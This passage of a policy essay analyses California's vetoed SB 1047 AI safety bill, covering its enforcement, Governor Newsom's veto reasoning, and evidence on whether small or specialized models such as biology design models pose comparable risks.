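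The harm did not have to be a critical harm. A single injury or a small amount of property damage could have been enough if the violation had caused it. Causation would often have been harder to prove for a missing document than for poor security. If a company left its weights unprotected and a thief copied them, the Attorney General could have argued that the violation had led to a theft of property, even though the property was the company's own.

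A missing protocol is also unlikely to pose an imminent threat when training begins, since the model cannot yet do anything. It might pose one months later, if the model has learned to break into computer networks and the company has no plan for containing it.

### How much force the duties had

On one view, these duties had little force, because a company could have ignored them, trained its model and paid nothing unless something went wrong. It might not have been caught. The bill required a developer to publish its protocol but not to register its training run, so a company that published nothing would not have alerted the Attorney General. Auditors might not have helped either, because the developer had to hire them, and a yearly audit could easily have come after the end of a run lasting a few months.

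The final bill was more lenient on this point than Anthropic had asked. The company wanted to limit enforcement before harm occurred, with exceptions that included failure to "develop, publish, or implement" a protocol. Its argument that the science was immature does not justify removing penalties for that failure. Experts may disagree about what a good protocol contains, but they can still tell when a company has none.

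Supporters could answer that an injunction might have cost a company more than a penalty. A court could have ordered the company in the example to stop training until it had a protocol. If its 100,000 chips had then stood idle for two weeks, the company would have lost about $67 million, compared with a maximum penalty of $14 million for a first violation. The loss would have been smaller if the company had found other work for the chips or written a protocol in a few days.

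Anthropic called this power "a vector for overreach" in its August letter, because the Attorney General could use it to enforce the whole bill before any harm had occurred. The usual requirement of irreparable injury might not have been much of an obstacle, because California's Supreme Court had made it easier for public authorities to get an injunction in a 1983 case about a hazardous waste site. If a law expressly allows injunctions and the authority will probably win its case, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. A company with no protocol would have had little to say about whether it had broken the law, so it would have had to argue that stopping would cause it that kind of harm.

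The bill would also have given the Attorney General ways to find out about a violation. Employees could report one, and the company could not lawfully punish them for it. The Attorney General could request a cluster operator's records on its largest customers. A company that trained on its own machines would have had no such operator, so whistleblowers would have mattered most at such a company.

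The threat of later liability would have deterred violations even if nobody discovered them at the time. After a disaster, the company would have had to explain to a court why it had trained the model without a plan, and it could have faced damages as well as penalties. It could not have shifted its liability to customers by contract, or escaped it through a subsidiary set up purposely and unreasonably to avoid it. This is a strong incentive for a large company with a lot to lose, but a weaker one for a company that could not pay for a catastrophe anyway, or whose managers think one is very unlikely.

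The duties would have been easy to enforce against a company that openly refused to write a protocol, because the violation would have been easy to prove and a court could have corrected it. They would have been harder to enforce against a company that trained in secret or published a protocol full of poor tests. To challenge poor tests, the Attorney General would have needed to show, before any harm had occurred, that a careful company would have tested its model differently, and experts could have testified on both sides. The abolished Division might have been able to challenge such a protocol sooner, but it might also have insisted on tests that proved useless.

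When Anthropic endorsed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, it contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase reasonably describes the drafts before August 2024, which required specific tests and assurance about their results. It fits the enrolled bill less well, because Anthropic's August 2024 letter had described the protocols required by that version as flexible policies whose details were up to the companies.

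### The ban on using or releasing a dangerous model

The strictest rule in the final bill applied after training. Under section 22603(c), a developer could not use a covered model or make it available to others if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban had the same exceptions as the duties before use or release, so a developer could have finished training a dangerous model and kept it for further study.

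Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly committee worried that this might only mean trying not to release it, so in June the committee added an explicit ban on commercial or public use. The enrolled bill extended the ban to use inside the company.

The committee also proposed the closest thing to a licence in any version of the bill. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a covered model, even if it believed the model was safe. A private auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division would have issued the certificate. The requirement would not have affected training, and the enrolled bill replaced it with a yearly audit that did not delay release.

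The final rule was therefore a conditional ban, and the developer had to decide for itself whether the risk was unreasonable. Unlike most of the bill's other safety duties, the ban did not mention reasonable care, so a company that tested its model carefully and wrongly concluded that it was safe might still have broken the law. However, a court would probably have considered what the company could have known when it judged whether the risk was unreasonable.

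The Attorney General could have sought an injunction if a company was about to release a dangerous model. A penalty for releasing such a model would also have been easier to obtain than one for a missing protocol, because the release could itself be an imminent threat to public safety. For an open-weight model, the injunction would have had to come before publication.

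## The governor's reasons, premise by premise

A California governor who vetoes a bill returns it to the legislature with a letter giving the reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mostly criticized the bill's choice of which models to cover and the evidence for that choice. He did not single out any of the bill's duties for criticism.

### What Newsom rejected and what he accepted

The letter contains four main objections:

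- The bill used the wrong trigger, meaning the measurable fact that brings a model under a legal duty. Newsom thought the key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks.
- By covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether people used a system in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
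- It was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not say how much the bill would curtail or by what route.

He did not define "trajectory analysis" either. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release from the same day, says he had asked a group of experts for one covering "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". This suggests he meant a study of how quickly the largest models' abilities were growing and where that would lead.

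The complaint had some basis, since the Assembly committee that amended the bill had doubted that 10^26 operations would prove to be the right threshold. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that leading AI researchers had helped craft the bill and that any suggestion it lacked empirical evidence was "patently absurd". But the reply cites no study showing that serious danger begins near 10^26 operations. A better answer is that the bill required a state agency to update this threshold every year. Newsom wanted a framework that kept pace with the technology, yet he did not mention this provision. He could fairly have objected that the agency could not change the $100 million figure.

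The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, went further than Newsom in *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), arguing that the safety measures themselves lacked a basis in evidence. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted companies to adopt safety protocols, and he wanted "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or no role for California, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

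These concessions separate Newsom from many of the bill's opponents. Lofgren and OpenAI wanted Congress to deal with the largest dangers. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), a letter sent to Newsom on 6 September, complained of unrealistic guarantees, liability regardless of fault, identity checks on computing customers and shutdown requirements. None of those complaints appears in the veto message. Newsom believed that developers needed safety protocols and that the law should act before a disaster, so he had already accepted much of the thinking behind the duties before training and needed a strong objection to the bill's coverage.

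### The argument from small models

The objection about false security can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. SB 1047 covers only models that are large and expensive to train.
2. Smaller, specialized models may be as dangerous as those models, or more so.
3. The public would therefore trust the law to control dangers that it does not reach.
4. This misplaced trust would make the bill worse than no law, or worse than another law that California could actually get.

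Newsom asserted the first three premises. The fourth is needed because someone could accept the other three and still sign the bill, believing that partial protection with some misplaced trust is better than none.

The first premise is nearly right. The whistleblower section applied to AI models of any size, and the developer of a covered model kept some responsibility for what other people made by fine-tuning it. The bill therefore had some bearing on a specialized model adapted from a covered one, but almost none of it applied to a specialized model trained from scratch for $5 million.

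Newsom stated the second premise as a possibility, writing that such models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". That is hard to deny, but a legislator cannot learn from it how likely the danger is or how soon it might arrive. Those questions depend on evidence about particular kinds of model. Even if the premise is true, it does not make the largest models any safer.

The third premise is a prediction about public opinion, and Newsom offered no evidence for it. Californians might not have been easily reassured. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The bill would also have made companies publish their safety protocols and redacted audit reports, which might have alarmed readers as easily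 as it reassured them. Any law that deals with part of a problem can give the impression that the state has dealt with all of it. Newsom had just signed 17 bills on generative AI, most of them much narrower than SB 1047, without raising this worry.

If a city requires sprinklers only in buildings above ten storeys, people in smaller buildings are still at risk. Most of us would take that as a reason to extend the rule. It would be a reason to repeal the rule only if, for example, the rule led people in smaller buildings to stop buying smoke alarms, and more of them died as a result than the sprinklers saved. Newsom's fourth premise requires the same kind of comparison between the harm a rule causes and the harm it prevents.

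The comparison with a better law takes a little more work. Let B be the net benefit of SB 1047 and A the larger net benefit of the better law. Let p be the chance of getting the better law after a veto, and q the chance of getting it after signing SB 1047. Leaving aside any delay:

- expected value of a veto = p × A
- expected value of signing = q × A + (1 − q) × B

If A = 10, B = 4 and q = 20%, numbers chosen only for illustration, signing is worth 2 + 3.2 = 5.2. A veto is then better only if the chance of getting the better law afterwards is above 52%. If q is 50%, signing is worth 7 and that chance must exceed 70%.

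If SB 1047 would have done any net good, the veto was right only if signing the bill would have made a better law much less likely. A false sense of security could have had that effect, by persuading voters and legislators that the work was finished. If SB 1047 would have done net harm, the veto is easier to defend, but that defence depends on the size of the harm, which Newsom did not try to estimate.

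The governor came closest to stating the fourth premise when he refused to "settle for" a law without the analysis he wanted and promised to work with the legislature on another. This implies that a better law was possible, but he did not explain why signing SB 1047 would have prevented one.

Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that tort law still applied in California despite the veto, so companies would use their own judgement about precautions and courts might hold them liable afterwards. But tort law already covered both small and large models, so the veto gave up the bill's extra protection against large models without adding any against small ones.

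### Extending the law instead of rejecting it

Several people replied that a gap in the bill's coverage is a reason to cover more models. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor with his own doubts about SB 1047, said on the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) that the governor's point about false security was, if anything, an argument for regulating every model. Michael Cohen, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line response to the veto message, suggested starting with the larger models and amending the law later to reach others.

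The veto has a decent defence against this reply, although Newsom did not make it. Only the legislature could have closed the gap, and after ten rounds of amendments and a national argument, many legislators would have been glad to leave the subject alone once the bill was signed. This is the most plausible form of the worry about false security, because it requires only a few dozen legislators to feel reassured, rather than millions of voters.

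Lowering the thresholds would also have been a poor way to catch dangerous small models. At $2 per chip-hour, a model trained with 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million. If the legislature had lowered both thresholds that far, startups and some university laboratories would have needed annual audits, a nine-part protocol and a full shutdown capability, mostly for harmless models. The law would still have missed a dangerous biology model trained with 10^23 operations. If the danger comes from what a model specializes in, the law needs a trigger other than size, and a state may find it harder to switch once it has built its regulations and audits around size.

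Californians would also have lost little protection by waiting if a better law had followed in the next session. In September 2024, no publicly known model met the bill's definition, and violations before 2026 would have carried no civil penalty.

I find nothing in this defence that requires a veto, however, unless the two laws would have got in each other's way.

The executive order that the 10^26 figure came from also set a far lower threshold for biology models, and California could similarly have added a second law. Waiting would do little harm only if a better law later passed, which nobody could guarantee.

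### Too narrow and too broad

Newsom complained that SB 1047 missed dangerous small models and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Rozenshtein found this puzzling because the governor seemed worried about innovation while criticizing the bill for not going far enough. In his statement, Wiener similarly described Newsom as claiming that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

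The two complaints are compatible. A rule that uses size as a stand-in for danger can make mistakes in both directions.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Large, costly model | Covered, as intended | Covered unnecessarily |
| Smaller, specialized model | Missed | Left alone, as intended |

But missing dangerous models is a reason to widen the law, while covering harmless ones is a reason to add exemptions. If the law relies on size alone, fixing either problem makes the other worse. A lower threshold covers more dangerous small models but also many more harmless ones, while a higher threshold exempts some harmless large models but also more dangerous ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the legislature would have needed a trigger that tracked danger more closely than size does. Newsom's two complaints are therefore best read as support for his first objection, that the law should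 be based on actual risk.

Newsom wanted the state to act before a catastrophe, but his objection has a drawback he did not discuss. A law with the trigger he preferred, either test results or a particular use, would normally begin to apply after some or all of the training was over. That would be too late to prevent the thefts and accidents that the duties before training were meant to address.

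His remark about basic functions was also somewhat misleading. The bill placed its safety duties on developers, so a bakery that used a covered model to write menus would have had none. The developer would not have needed a separate assessment for menus either. Mowshowitz points out that the bill did not restrict functions at all, whereas a law organized by function would have to. Newsom was right in a narrower sense, because a company that spent $200 million training a model solely to answer customers' questions would have had the same duties as one selling a general-purpose model. But a model's intended purpose does not limit what it can do. A model good enough at chemistry to answer a paint company's customers may also be able to help someone make a poison.

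### Regulating uses or regulating models

Newsom's third objection was that the bill ignored how people used a system. It is part of a longer-running dispute over whether the law should regulate AI models or how people use them.

Timothy Lee argued for the second approach in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagined a legislator in 1984 who foresaw that terrorists might use computer chips to set off bombs and voyeurs might use them in hidden cameras. The legislator requires Intel and Motorola to test every chip for unreasonable risks before selling it. Lee thought this would be a mistake, because safety is not a property of a chip. The same image sensor can go into an ordinary phone or a spy camera, and people can tell which only from the finished device.

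Lee took the same view of AI models. Someone has to combine a model with other components to make a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a self-driving car, and a regulator needs to know whether the product can act in the physical world, who will buy it and whether a person checks its decisions. He thought legislators would make more progress by asking specific questions, such as how to approve medical apps or whether companies' hiring software discriminates, than by asking whether a model is dangerous. He also thought SB 1047 was light-touch in some ways, and that rules for finished systems could easily turn out stricter.

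AEI, a conservative think tank, compared the bill to penalizing carmakers for accidents. The analogy is less helpful to opponents than it looks, because the law regulates carmakers as well as drivers. Drivers are responsible for how they drive, but carmakers must meet safety standards before they sell a car, and courts can hold them liable for defects.

A reader of Lee's article objected that rules for finished systems might come too late, since people can copy, modify and hide a model once its weights are public or stolen. The reader wrote that regulating systems is enough if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but that the law should treat models more like fissile material if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

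Mowshowitz made a similar case at greater length. He argued that a sufficiently general model can be used for almost any purpose, so a rule against one use does not stop someone who ignores it. If the weights are public, the developer cannot enforce any rule. He also thought that future models might act harmfully without anyone choosing to misuse them. In his view, only the developer is well placed to prevent these harms, and it has to do so before the model leaves its control.

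Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post sympathetic to the bill, tests the use-based reading of Newsom's message with two examples. In the first, a company called LegalCo fine-tunes an OpenAI model for paralegal work, and it seems reasonable to hold LegalCo responsible for the result. In the second, al-Qaeda fine-tunes a Meta model for terrorism. A rule for users would then depend on al-Qaeda complying with California regulations, which is unlikely.

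The two examples involve different kinds of harm, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. Whether a legal assistant, a loan-scoring program or a medical tool is safe depends heavily on its setting, and the company using it can usually be identified and has something to lose. Newsom's three tests (high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data) suit those cases but are a poor fit for most of SB 1047's critical harms. Somebody who asks an ordinary chatbot for help growing a pathogen is not using it in a high-risk environment or giving it sensitive data. The tests would work better for a model that controls part of a power grid. They would not help with weights stolen during training, because nobody is using the model yet.

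Use-based rules also had critics among the people who welcomed the veto. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had opposed SB 1047, thought Newsom was wise to veto it but warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* about what might replace it. California already required businesses bidding for state contracts to document their uses of generative AI, which he compared to filing paperwork every time you wanted to do something new with a computer. He added that limiting such rules to important uses might not help much, because official definitions tend to be broad, and "critical infrastructure" includes casinos and ballparks.

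On the podcast, Ball said he preferred what he called conduct-based regulation. The state would start from existing law, which already forbids most harmful conduct, and add to it only where experience revealed a gap, as it had with some malicious deepfakes. Rozenshtein thought sector-by-sector regulation was the only realistic future. Lawyers who use AI to write briefs, for example, already have a duty not to cite cases that do not exist, and other professions could work out equivalent duties. Both objected to paperwork for its own sake. But under Ball's approach the state would wait for demonstrated harm, which is a serious drawback if the first such harm could be a catastrophe. Newsom himself had written that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

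Mowshowitz expected use-based rules to fall hardest on the people SB 1047 had left alone. He pointed to AB 2013, which Newsom had signed the day before or earlier that month,

 and which makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data whatever the size of the system. That is a rule about transparency more than use, but it does show that a law without a size threshold reaches small developers too.

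### The dispute over Newsom's sincerity

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe that Newsom had vetoed it for covering too little. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked whether a single person in California thought this was the real reason. She saw reasonable arguments for and against the bill but didn't think this was one of them, and she blamed lobbyists. Mowshowitz argued that a lower threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign. That is hard to dispute given what the governor had been saying.

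On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom told a Salesforce conference that he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He added that some of the other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical". Lee quotes him as particularly worried about the open-source community. In the veto message, Newsom did not mention open source and mainly objected that the bill left out too many models.

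Critics also pointed to money and friendships. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California in the first half of 2024, on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. One was Ron Conway, who lobbied against the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and leading opponent of the bill, hired Newsom's confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist.

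Newsom's choice of experts to advise him on new guardrails raised further suspicion. Two of the three, Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, had opposed SB 1047, according to *California’s AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Astral Codex Ten quotes a report that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup.

This shows that opponents had good access to the governor, but not that access decided the matter. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that supporters, including Hollywood celebrities, lobbied him too. Newsom had also recently signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, despite objections from a trade group that represents Meta, Google and Amazon. Todd O'Boyle of that group denied that Newsom was too close to the industry, and said that a governor naturally pays attention to a large employer and source of tax revenue. Political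 scientist Thad Kousser offered KQED a more charitable explanation: a governor who can't predict a bill's technical effects, and who hears many people in the industry call it dangerous, may decide that wrongly vetoing it is safer than wrongly signing it.

Newsom's account of his deliberations fits Kousser's explanation fairly well. A few days before the veto, he said SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was".

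Others believed at least part of the message. Ball believed Newsom's promise to regulate AI further and pointed to the 17 bills the governor had already signed. Strange Loop Canon's *AI Bill Vetoed, What's Next* interprets the message as a real worry about regulating general capabilities instead of uses. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, warned the bill's opponents that Newsom now wanted a law covering models of every size, and that they would regret rejecting a narrow one. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI, even though his message criticized the bill for leaving small models out.

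Wiener's office said it would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill, and Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the legislature. This makes it less likely that the bill's exclusion of smaller models was the decisive reason for the veto, because Newsom had more than six months to ask for them to be included. Wiener still welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role in reducing them.

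If the governor's real reason was to protect innovation, the veto may still have been right, but that would need separate evidence. Mowshowitz proposed testing it with share prices. On the day of the "chilling effect" remark, the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, a betting site, and he saw no substantial movement in technology shares. He saw none after the veto either, and concluded that investors did not expect the bill to harm the industry much.

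The test can rule out only a large effect. If investors had expected the bill to cut the chipmaker Nvidia's share price by 5%, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances should have raised the price by about 0.26 × 5% = 1.3%. Nvidia's shares often move more than that in a day for unrelated reasons. Opponents also feared most for startups and open-weight developers, and harm to them might hardly have affected the share prices of the largest companies.

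Newsom's motives matter to the fourth premise, because the chance of a better law after the veto depended partly on what he was willing to sign. A governor who mainly wanted to protect the industry would have been unlikely to accept a stricter law covering more models. The successor law he signed a year later again put its main duties on large developers. His motives have no bearing on whether small models are dangerous or whether the bill would have falsely reassured the public.

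## Whether smaller, specialized models can be as dangerous

Newsom wrote of "smaller, specialized" models, but a model often has only one of these properties. A chatbot that runs on a laptop is small but general. A model trained only on DNA is specialized, and it may have taken more computing to train than the chatbot. Other models are small only compared with today's leading models, because developers have learned to match the abilities of older leading models with much less computing.

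These three cases need separate answers. In each, the danger must be the kind SB 1047 addressed (mass casualties, $500 million of damage caused in certain ways, or comparable harm), because a model that causes only lesser harms is not "equally or even more dangerous" in the sense relevant to the bill.

### Biological design models

The best evidence for the governor's premise comes from biology. A biological design model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released with its weights, code and data, predicts the next letter in a stretch of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that it can help classify mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and can write DNA sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. The peer-reviewed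 version appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. With ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, a researcher supplies part of a protein, or keywords for what it should do, and the model fills in the rest.

Such tools could speed up the design of drugs and vaccines. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the worry that somebody could also use them to design a new pathogen or toxin, or to get a dangerous sequence past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

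Brixi and colleagues estimated the training compute of several of these models. The table's third column compares their estimates with SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple needed to reach 10^26 | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion weights | 2.25×10^24 | 44 | Yes |
| ESM3, 98 billion weights | 1.07×10^24 | 93 | Yes |
| xTrimo, 100 billion weights | 6×10^23 | 167 | Yes |
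| Evo 1, 7 billion weights | 1.26×10^22 | 7,900 | No |

These models would also have cost far less to train than the bill's $100 million threshold. Under the report's earlier assumptions, training Evo 2 would cost about $3 million at $2 per chip-hour. The true cost may be several times higher, because biology teams don't always use their chips as efficiently as those assumptions imply. For example, xTrimo took a quarter of Evo 2's computation, but its developers used 768 of Nvidia's older A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. If the chips ran the whole time, that is 3 million chip-hours, or $6 million at the same rate.

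The ESM3 estimate belongs to the largest version, which outsiders can use only through the company's servers. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give the same figure for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but this is almost certainly a mistake. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion weights, and the training data came to 771 billion tokens:

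- 6 × 1.4×10^9 × 7.71×10^11 = about 6.5×10^21 operations for one pass through the data

The developer would have had to train on the data about 15 times to reach even 10^23 operations. So the version of ESM3 that people can run at home probably used less training compute than any threshold a government has seriously proposed.

### The 10^23 threshold for biology

The lower threshold in Executive Order 14110, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Developers of models above it had to report on their cybersecurity, testing for dangerous abilities and other efforts to manage risk. The order did not require them to get approval, and it did not set a standard that the models had to meet.

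When the order was new, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified only one model above the order's threshold. That model, xTrimo, came from Tsinghua University and a company based in China, so it was largely out of reach of an American reporting rule. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Epoch found that the computing used for such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At that rate, the developers of those other models would have needed about a year to cross the threshold with their next models.

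That growth does not seem to have continued among the largest models. Eightfold annual growth for two years after xTrimo would have produced a model trained with nearly 4×10^25 operations. But Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey that includes models from 2026, still puts the largest biology training runs at around 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the largest runs in the rest of AI. Epoch's explanation is that progress depends more on the amount of good biological data than on computing power, and it suspects that computing power may matter even less for the abilities relevant to misuse.

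If that is right, a low compute threshold fits biology better than one of 10^26 operations, but still poorly. Narrower tools tend to need even less compute. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as specialized protein models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape.

The word "primarily" left another gap in the order. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens of data. Epoch pointed out that the developer of such a model could include all of the some seven billion known protein sequences, and biology would still be a minority of the data. The model would then have met neither of the order's thresholds, though it might be as capable in biology as a smaller model that did. An existing example is Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations, mostly on text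 but partly on protein and gene databases.

The European Union's rules have a similar gap. Guidelines from the European Commission treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. ESM3's largest version easily meets the first condition but can't generate human language, so Qureshi and colleagues concluded that the EU's AI Act does not meaningfully regulate it. They want the Commission to use its power to designate individual models. This matters for the debate over SB 1047 because lowering a law's threshold for training operations doesn't bring narrow models under it unless its definition of a covered model also fits them.

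### How dangerous the biology models are

Few developers have checked whether smaller, specialized models are dangerous. Epoch's survey covers 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including the leading general chatbots that biologists use. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had reported tests for dangerous abilities. Most of these were chatbots. Among the other models, 1.4% had any documented safeguard. The percentages are approximate because language models extracted most of this information from published papers. A missing assessment also doesn't by itself suggest that a model is dangerous, since many of these models perform tasks for which few people would expect a safety report, such as predicting whether a drug molecule will bind to a protein.

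RAND, a research organization, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ranked AI biological tools by concern, choosing 57 of the most advanced from an initial 1,131 for a closer look. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should assess them case by case. The other 29, about half, need no immediate action. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and many such tools need only modest computing.

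This supports part of what Newsom wrote. Specialists who reviewed small, specialized models found about a dozen that worried them, most of which cannot be recalled. But RAND itself describes existing assessments as mostly static and descriptive. A Red rating marks a tool for urgent attention but does not establish that anyone could use it to cause mass casualties. The index was also not designed to measure whether a tool is more dangerous than a leading general model.

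Evo 2 is one of the few narrow models whose developers tested for danger. They left out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. In tests, Evo 2 was bad at predicting the sequences of such viruses, and its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins functioned. When the team tried to get it to produce proteins from human viruses, the results were essentially random. On this evidence, the released version of the largest model in the table is a poor tool for working on human viruses. But Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that further training for a specific task might undo the precaution. Nobody can prevent such training, because the model's weights are public.

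Researchers disagree about how much any of these models would help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Peppin and others that found current biological tools unlikely to add to real-world risk, and two others from that year that described a significant increase as highly likely. Qureshi's team divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged whether ESM3 might make each one easier. They thought it plausible that it would for four of the steps, but acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

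A simple calculation shows why people can accept that result and still disagree about the danger. Suppose that an attacker must succeed at all seven steps, that each has a 50% chance, and that the chances are independent. If a model raises four of the chances to 60%, then:

- without the model: 0.5^7 = about 0.8%
- with the model: 0.6^4 × 0.5^3 = about 1.6%

The model has doubled the attacker's chances. Now suppose that one of the other three steps succeeds only 1% of the time. The model still doubles the overall chance, but from about 0.016% to 0.032%. Someone who thinks that the remaining steps are very hard will see a small danger, and someone who thinks that a capable group could manage them will see a large one. Computer models of proteins can't settle which of them is right. (The numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent, because a group that is good at one is likely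 to be good at others.)

In spring 2026, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, which described recent progress in these tools as "steady, incremental". Progress of that kind gives no reason to expect the hard steps to disappear suddenly.

A successful attack would be a critical harm under the bill, since weapons that cause mass casualties came first on its list. Narrow biology models are therefore the one group of small models with a direct route to the worst outcomes the bill addressed. The likelihood of such an attack depends on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes ranking biological AI by capability, accessibility and consequences together. It rates data analysis as low risk and the design of genetic circuits as moderate risk, because a circuit design needs much further work to become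 dangerous. The tiers are meant to guide governments, not to measure risk.

Narrow models also require expertise to use. Someone who doesn't know what protein they want will get little from ESM3. A general model can supply some of that expertise, which makes the distinction between small and large models less clear. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when somebody connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI that can plan, or puts it inside an agent that designs, tests and revises on its own. Qureshi and colleagues likewise expect language models without working safeguards to help beginners use tools like ESM3.

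In that situation, SB 1047 would not have covered the biology tool, but it would have required the developer of a covered general model to consider what the model could do when connected to other tools or combined with other software. The bill would therefore have addressed the general model's role in the most worrying combination, though it could have done nothing about an expert who needed only the biology tool.

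### Small general models

The second group consists of language, image and voice models that can run on a single computer. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) makes the most detailed case that these are dangerous. Puri, a researcher at RAND, counted language models with fewer than 30 billion weights as small. Training a 30-billion-weight model on ten trillion tokens would take about 1.8×10^24 operations, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a fiftieth of SB 1047's threshold.

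Puri first measured how quickly smaller models have become more capable. He downloaded the results of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had reached a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed for an average of 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year.

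Puri's result concerns the number of weights, which can fall sharply without any fall in training compute. A developer who trains a model a tenth as large on ten times as much text uses the same number of operations. Many companies train small models for longer than they need to, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. The result shows that dangerous users will need less equipment to run a model of a given ability, but not that its developer needed only a tenth of the computing to make it.

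The 35% score was well below the leaderboard's best of 52%, and by 2026 the strongest closed models were far ahead of both. Puri also notes that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, which would make small models look more useful than they are.

In the second half of his study, Puri asks what a malicious person could do with this equipment. He took several real campaigns, broke each into the text, images and speech it required, and measured how much computation small models needed to produce the same amount. He ran each simulation many times with different assumptions about, for example, the length of an email or the size of the model.

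| Campaign | Real case he used | Amount simulated | Would it be a critical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a network company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees | No, the loss is less than a tenth of $500 million |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts during the Brexit referendum debate | About 65,000 posts in two weeks | Only if a court found it comparable to the listed harms |
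| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images | About 100,000 images | No, although it could ruin many lives |
| Voice cloning | Telephone scams that imitate a relative | A live conversation | No, unless the losses were enormous |

The last column applies SB 1047's definition to Puri's cases and is not part of his work. He found that a single older data-centre chip or a high-end Apple desktop computer could handle nearly all the campaigns. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even his highest estimates.

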